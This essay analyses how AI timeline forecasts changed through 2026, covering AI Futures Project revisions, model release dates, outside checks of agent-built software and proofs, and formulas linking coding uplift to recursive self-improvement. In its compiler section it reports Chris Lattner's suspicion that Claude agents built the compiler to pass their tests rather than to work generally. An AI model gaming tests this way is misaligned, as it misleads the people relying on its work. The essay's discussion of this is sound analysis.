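The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from underestimating Cybench, but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that revenue began the year at about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated how much AI would worry the public.

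The respondents to AI Digest's survey were unusually bullish about AI. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet this half forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The survey therefore provides little evidence for choosing between short and long timelines (forecasts of how soon AI will reach some milestone), with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

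In a smaller survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters directly whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The deadline is still two years away.

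When METR asked both groups to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, their answers moved to 20.5% and 18%. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether such an AI would exist than about how it would affect the pace of research. They still disagreed sharply about the consequences. Superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The survey had 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little. A doubled pace at one company would not meet the survey's test, but it does make 8% look low.

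### Forecasters who were too slow

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, missed by decades. It estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when someone would be able to afford it, and its answer centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger models would keep getting better, but says the date is no longer plausible. The report's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. Its large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

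Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made smaller errors in both directions. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explained why he expected slower progress. He had thought models might already manage eight-hour tasks by then, but they could not. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days.

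By the following spring Greenblatt had reversed this. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. He had expected models to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's if the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas, but the actual factor seemed to be about 20. In his own trial, agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was poor. He now put the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 at about 26%.

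Greenblatt was still cautious about how much AI was already speeding up work. In April 2026 Redwood Research published his guess that AI let Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast. In his formula, that makes AI progress about 1.18 times as fast (⅔ × 1.55^0.55 + ⅓). The AI Futures Project reads METR's October assessment to mean that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Models improved in the six months between, so Greenblatt's guess may have been right when he made it. But he had also expected AI to take about four years to replace human coders.

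Dwarkesh Patel changed position more abruptly. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits such models even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which new training methods work and can find out by trying many.

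Greenblatt's work exposes a weakness in this argument, since research at AI companies usually requires either expensive experiments or good judgment about which ones to run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still objects to short timelines on the grounds that current models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

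### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading laboratory would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a laboratory would prefer, on its own, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The Automated Coder dates below are medians, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before the date as after it.

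| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | Less than 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

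The December dates came from a new model that extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when coding would be automated. By April the trend looked faster because METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than the three-year tasks he had required before.

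The August change was small and had more to do with method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) worried that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so they added two other ways to estimate when it would arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. To their surprise, all three methods gave similar dates. They also raised their estimate of real progress to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

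By far the largest change came in November, mostly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. By this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting the trend. Extending employees' estimates of their uplift put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, put it in February 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

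The change relies heavily on one uncertain number. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and a figure near 1.3 would remove most of the reason for the new dates. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, so outside forecasters cannot check it.

### The range of opinion in late 2026

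Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has one of the shortest forecasts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel summarises it as a one-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on the most advanced models until security and safety research catch up. Mowshowitz, who describes this forecast as a response to METR's report, gives a little less than even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

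In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put his median for full automation at 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. They were closer on the chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world where that explosion happens as in one where it doesn't.

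Erdil doubts that benchmark scores are a good measure of progress towards replacing people, so he can accept rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect replacement to take a long time. His timeline seems to have shortened since April 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they expected AGI to take about three decades. They were then launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so predicting a distant date was unlikely to help them promote it.

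In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the cause and the consequences. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would give them more computing power for experiments. If experiment compute were twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts that AI could account for most of the acceleration, because researchers would have to work about seven times as fast. Researchers with that much help should be willing to lose 91% of their experiment compute to keep AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the newest models, which implies that those models made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

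That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked about a different company and compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, which leaves out some of the total benefit of AI. Tadepalli's stronger argument is that even if AI takes over AI research, it may still need data from other fields before it can outdo experts there. METR's report contains no evidence on that question.

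In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) challenged forecasts of time horizons, the length of task that agents can do, by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, time horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Those forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal work was only two or three times. Part of the difference may come from projecting METR's scale beyond the tasks METR has tested. Naam's numbers are good evidence against using time horizons to predict when AI will replace staff, but Anthropic's progress could have doubled even if its agents fail at most long tasks.

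### Do forecasts follow the evidence or the news?

Frequent revision is not a fault in itself, since a forecaster who ignored a large surprise would deserve less trust. These forecasters also started with wide ranges. In August 2026 Lifland's middle 80% for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. But that range gave only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, and three months later Lifland thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive that year. So large a move suggests that the August forecast had not taken good account of the available evidence.

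A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision. If revisions tend to go the same way, the forecaster has been reacting too little each time. Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier three times in a row between December 2025 and November 2026. Three random moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence of underreaction. Mowshowitz thinks underreaction was widespread, and that many people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing similar changes.

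Greenblatt's revisions look more like overreaction. His estimate of the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and back to about 26% in little over a year. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes a podcast on AI, describes similar swings across the field. Short timelines were popular in early 2025, unpopular later that year and popular again in early 2026, while AI became a little more useful every month.

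People show most clearly that they are following evidence when they say beforehand what would change their minds. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that if Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3. By his formula, AI progress would then be 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly what the AI Futures Project later inferred from METR's report. Anyone who accepts both that inference and Greenblatt's formula has a reason, set out before the November headlines, to shorten their forecast. Tadepalli moved the other way, endorsing METR's findings at first but deciding within three weeks of the report that people were "updating too quickly".

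## What companies released, when, and which results outsiders checked

If AI were speeding up its own development, new models might arrive closer together, which anyone can check by looking up their launch dates. The table lists the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, leaving out smaller versions and minor updates.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) | Gemini 1.0 (December) |
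| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (preview in September) | Claude 3 Opus (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (by October), GPT-6.2 Astra (by mid-November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Mythos Preview (April, limited access), Claude Opus 5.5 (by early November), Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 4 (by December) |

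Whether the intervals between releases have shortened depends on which model names one counts. Google has consistently released whole-number generations about a year apart. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and at most 15 to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic's Opus line appears to speed up the most, with 444 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4 but 73 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

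Much of this comes from how the companies name their models. The 444 days separate Claude 3 Opus from Claude Opus 4, whereas the 73 days separate Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6. During the longer gap, Anthropic also released two Sonnet models that were better than Claude 3 Opus at most tasks. During its 29-month gap, OpenAI released o1 and o3, which brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

Counting launches has the same weakness. A company whose models gain 12 points a year on some index can release two models six points apart or six models two points apart, and its rate of progress is the same either way. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so both could train models more often even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Shorter gaps between launches are therefore only slightly more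 likely if AI is accelerating progress than if it isn't. A rise in the capability gained per month would be better evidence, and time horizons and capability indices track that more directly.

### Products that came late or not at all

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a large one, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year. It released Haiku that autumn but never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Its next large model, Claude Opus 4, came out eleven months after the promise.

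OpenAI has had delays too. In May 2024 it demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera. It planned to give the voice feature to a first group of paying users in June, but most paying users got it in September, and the camera followed in December. OpenAI planned to release a model with downloadable weights in June 2025, postponed it twice and released it in August.

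Other products came out when the companies said they would. Google said in December 2023 that it would release Gemini Ultra early the next year, and did so in February. In February 2025, Sam Altman said GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away, and they came out about two weeks and six months later, respectively.

Delays of a few months are common in software and are weak evidence about the pace of research. It is harder to tell why a model has not been released at all. It may have disappointed its makers, it may cost too much to run for customers, or staff may be using it inside the company.

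### Models that outsiders cannot use

Companies test and use new models before releasing them, so the public sees where a company was some time ago. If a company makes steady progress for a year while this delay shrinks from six months to three, the public sees fifteen months' worth of improvement in that year, which looks like an acceleration although research went no faster. If the delay instead grows from three months to six, the public sees only nine months' worth, so a growing delay can hide a real acceleration.

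The gap also makes it easy for companies to answer doubters by saying that their best model is not out yet. OpenAI's o3 is a reason to be cautious about that answer. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that o3 had scored about 76% on its test of visual puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, which it never sold.

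Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model, but they can sometimes check its work. Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Verification in Lean does not show where an idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and a colleague were using on a related one, which OpenAI denied.

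### A browser and a compiler

Software is harder to judge than a proof. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that the agents worked for a week without human help. Cursor's chief executive posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post got over 6 million views.

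Cursor announced its agent-built browser before publishing a version that others could run. In the first outside check, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried the latest 100 versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly, which it must do before anyone can run it. Cursor then added build instructions, and three days after that check Willison (2026) got the browser running, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus icon.

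Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, rated the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), among the worst 5% of systems it sees. The company expected changes to take about four times as long as in a well-built system. polyglotfacto, a forum commenter who works on the browser engine Servo, objected that the browser's method of updating the screen did not follow web standards, and thought Cursor's approach could never lead to a working browser.

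Software Improvement Group also estimated that writing that much code would take about 110 person-years. But that estimate reflects the amount of code, much of which may have been unnecessary. Later in January, Willison (2026) described a basic browser that one engineer and one agent had built in three days with 20,000 lines of code, compared with the more than one million lines Cursor's agents had written.

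Anthropic's showpiece was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one in two weeks for just under $20,000. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build a working version of Linux, with some help from GCC, the long-established free compiler. The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into designing tests that showed them what to fix. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had them use GCC to narrow down which files their compiler was compiling incorrectly.

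Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, which allows a rare comparison of releases on a fixed task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini's way of running the agents was also new, so the model may not account for all of this large improvement.

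Anthropic published the compiler's code with its full history, so reviewers could run their own tests. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler handled all 2,844 C files in the Linux kernel without an error, but the build failed at the step that joins them into one program. A database compiled with it gave correct answers but took over two hours on a test that the same database finished in ten seconds when GCC compiled it without optimisation. Carlini had already warned that the compiler produced inefficient code and did not work for every project.

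Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's design in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it real progress, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but saw "nothing novel" in it. He suspected that the agents had built the compiler to pass their tests, and that it would not work well on code the tests did not cover.

Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, ran two of these tools on the compiler and found 11 basic bugs. OpenAI's Codex fixed them, guided only by the failing examples and reference compilers. About 200,000 random programs from each tool then revealed no more errors. This is evidence against Lattner's suspicion, at least for the parts of C that the tools cover. Regehr was impressed, but thought people who work on production compilers would not find the compiler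 useful even as a prototype.

### A proof that computers can check

Many C compilers already existed, and Lattner thinks Claude had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM. OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication had no such example to follow. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ multiplications to multiply two grids of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2.

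In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better. Doubling the size of the grids multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the new method, compared with about 5.2 with the old record.

Outside researchers re-proved the faster method within a month. OpenAI had shown that such algorithms exist without constructing them. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, each supplied one. Pass starts from a trick for getting *c* + 2 products of polynomials out of only *c* multiplications. The gain is a factor of 1 + 2/*c*, but the polynomials going in are longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/*c*. Using the trick over and over gives any exponent above

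(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this comes to 2.367, which beats the old record of 2.371. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the expression approaches 9/4.

The proof that no method can do better surprised experts more. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science. The argument, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Repeating this would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist.

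OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean. By 5 December an outside group had rebuilt it from scratch and run it through two checking programs, both of which accepted it, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The Lean version leaves out the division operation that the paper allows, but Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent.

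This is about the strongest evidence possible that AI can do original work where a computer can check the answer. The model could not have copied the proof, and readers don't have to trust OpenAI to know that the theorem is true. The checks don't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much people guided it or what the attempt cost.

The proof is much weaker evidence about software work in general. The theorem fits in a short file, and a computer can check whether a proof of it is correct. A good browser can't be defined so briefly, and a program can pass every test while being slow, insecure or almost impossible to change. The new multiplication method is also useless in practice. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that its overheads are too large for it to help with matrices of any realistic size, including those in AI training.

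Recognising what a result means is also separate work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the unreleased model that wrote the paper had along the way solved another problem, open since the 1970s. OpenAI did not notice until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. If models keep producing results faster than people can read them, reading could become a bottleneck in mathematics, as code review did at Anthropic.

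### The falling cost of a given score

Long projects with many agents can be expensive. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of several million dollars for Cursor's browser. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for programming projects, Carlini's $20,000 compiler would cost about $1,500 to build a year later.

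The cost of reaching a given score has fallen at very different rates on different tests. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

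Cheaper AI spreads existing abilities quickly. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most advanced models. Lower costs could also speed up research by letting a laboratory run more agents on the same budget. But the 13-fold fall in cost is steady, and an acceleration would require the rate to rise. The fall also applies only to scores that some model has already reached, and the first model to reach a new level can still cost more than the first to reach the previous one.

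## Models that link faster coding to faster AI progress

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much AI research speeds up when coding gets faster, which cannot be determined from release dates and demonstrations. Some estimate the pace of AI progress from the amount of code that staff produce, while others infer how much AI must be helping from the pace of progress.

### From more code to more research

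Amdahl's law gives the most cautious forward estimate: if coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant code can only double their output.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, someone who gets code almost for free may try five versions of an idea instead of one. The fifth version is usually worth less than the first, but it is worth something. In July 2026 Kwa published a formula that allows for this:

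*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

- *U* is the researcher's uplift, meaning how many times as much research they produce with AI as without it.
- *β* is the share of their time that went on coding before AI.
- *g* is how many times as much code they produce in an hour of coding.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking or designing experiments. At 0 it can't make up for it at all, just as extra left shoes are no use without right ones.

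The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. When *σ* is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, it approaches *U* = *g*^*β*, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, and uplift no longer has an upper limit.

The choice of *σ* matters a great deal if only coding speed is known. If coding has a half share and becomes ten times as fast, uplift is 1.8 under Amdahl's law, 3.2 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 5.5 if *σ* is 2. Kwa avoids relying on coding speed alone by starting from *M*, the increase in the total amount of code, which equals *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1). The total depends on how researchers spend their time as well as on their speed. If extra code were nearly useless to them, they would move their hours to other work and the total would rise by less.

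### The eightfold figure

Kwa sets *M* to 8, a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The introduction describes it as engineers' current output compared with 2021–2025, but the main text describes it as the output of a "typical engineer" in the second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024. Kwa treats it as an average for all contributors, compared with 2021–2024.

The last two baselines agree because lines of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The first differs somewhat because output was already climbing in 2025 and had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of that year. A few people running many agents can also raise the average above a typical engineer's output. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months as a contributor, which can include people who work on products and do no research.

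In the Cobb-Douglas case where coding has a share of one half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other values of *σ* barely change the uplift.

| *σ* | Uplift if coding is 10 times as fast | Coding speed needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift with 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
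| 1 | 3.2 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The first row is impossible because researchers who need code and other work in fixed proportions would never want more than twice as much code, even if it were free. Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much, so the extra code must have some value to them unless the effort spent on it is wasted.

The agreement in the last column is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of *σ* nearly cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If output rose 20-fold, values of *σ* between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.

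The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa uses 50% because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others thought reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. The uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI, which Anthropic could check from its own records but outsiders cannot.

### If much of the code is worth little

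In the estimate, a new line of code also counts as much as an old one. Kwa tries a version in which AI makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast when it makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the old coding was low-stakes.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where AI was allowed as on tasks where it wasn't. Kwa divides the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83, which leaves 4.4 times as much code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were worthless, staff would be producing only 2.2 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be about 1.5.

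Kwa thinks a figure that low is unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and newer models do not seem to write much wordier code, so longer code explains little of the increase.

The argument's weaker assumption is that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. Kwa mentions METR staff who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, and admits that writing code with AI may be more fun than writing by hand. An uplift of 1.5 to 3 seems consistent with what Anthropic published. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour counts for a little over half of research and algorithms for two thirds of AI progress, an uplift in that range makes AI progress about 1.2 to 1.55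 times as fast.

That estimate covers coding agents in spring 2026 and excludes any help AI gives with other work. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Working backwards from faster progress

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and asks how much AI must be helping researchers if AI caused the doubling.

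AI companies improve their models by using more computing power for training and by finding better algorithms. Anthropic has called these better algorithms compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that the new method does as well as the old one with half the computing power. According to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Amodei has said that every leading company regularly discovers small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2 and very occasionally finds one of about 10.

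Suppose algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress, and training runs keep growing at their usual rate. If algorithms improve *a* times as fast as before, total progress is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) times as fast. Doubling the rate of total progress then requires *a* = (1 + *s*)/*s*. Algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if they supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds.

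Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its usual trend, making labour four times as productive only doubles the pace of research. In general, under these assumptions, speeding up research by a factor of *a* requires making labour *a*² times as productive.

| Total progress | Labour uplift if algorithms supply half | Labour uplift if algorithms supply two thirds |
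|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 times as fast | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 times as fast | 25 | 16 |

The rows cover the range that METR's researchers thought plausible. Squaring the first column turns a moderately uncertain estimate of progress into a very uncertain estimate of uplift.

Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping up the old pace takes 50% more research effort every year, normally supplied by hiring and new chips. At 2.5 times the pace, research uses up two and a half years' worth of ideas in one year, so effort has to grow 2.8-fold. Hiring and chips still supply only a factor of 1.5, so AI has to supply the rest. Since labour is only half of research, the labour uplift must grow 3.4-fold a year just to hold the new pace. An uplift of 6.3 at the start would have to reach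 about 11 after six months.

Researchers disagree about how much labour uplift it takes to double progress. Greenblatt puts it at 5.3 and says the AI Futures Project's model puts it at about 8, as far as he understands it. Anthropic implied a much higher figure. It wrote in April 2026, as quoted by Redwood Research, that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, so the required uplift would be about 40. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, Anthropic was in effect assuming that labour counts for only about a quarter of research, compared with a little over half in Greenblatt's formula.

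Six months later METR found that progress had roughly doubled, although Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of only about 12, well below 40. So labour probably counts for more than Anthropic assumed, or something else contributed to the acceleration.

The obvious candidate is the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli expects a company to give more productive researchers. If labour uplift and experiment compute both reached 2.5 times their usual level, research would go 2.5 times as fast and total progress would double, without a labour uplift of 6 or 10. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.5 alone would make progress only 1.44 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, likewise concludes that AI's share of the acceleration would fall below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

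How much credit AI should get depends partly on how the chips moved to research are counted, because the company would have had less reason to move them if AI had not made its researchers more productive. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of the extra chips still matters for forecasts, because a company can move chips from customers to researchers only once, and after that it has to buy more chips.

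Cotra's figure of 10 is also hard to reconcile with the survey of OpenAI researchers, whose answers implied an uplift of only about 1.3 over an older model.

### When progress speeds itself up

Even if faster coding raises the pace of AI progress, the pace will keep rising only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two ways in which today's algorithms affect how quickly new ones arrive. First, earlier discoveries can directly make later ones easier or harder to find. In most fields they make them harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. Second, better algorithms make more capable models, which do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the second effect outweighs the first.

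A simple case shows where the threshold lies. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r*, which economists call the returns to research, be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

- If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last one. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes the same time, and progress is fast but steady.
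- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 0.7 times the time. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take a little over four and the one after that three.
- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long as the last, and progress slows down although AI does all the research.

When *r* is 2, the shrinking doubling times never add up to more than about 20 months, however many doublings there are, so the arithmetic would allow unlimited progress within that time. Real algorithms must reach some limit before then, but the calculation shows why people who think *r* is well above 1 expect such rapid progress.

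In practice *r* has to be higher than 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, an effect known as stepping on toes. Doubling their number therefore less than doubles the speed of research. If it speeds research up by a factor of 1.74, the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to 1.25. If research also needs experiments, and labour has a weight of 0.55 as in Greenblatt's formula, the threshold rises to 2.3.

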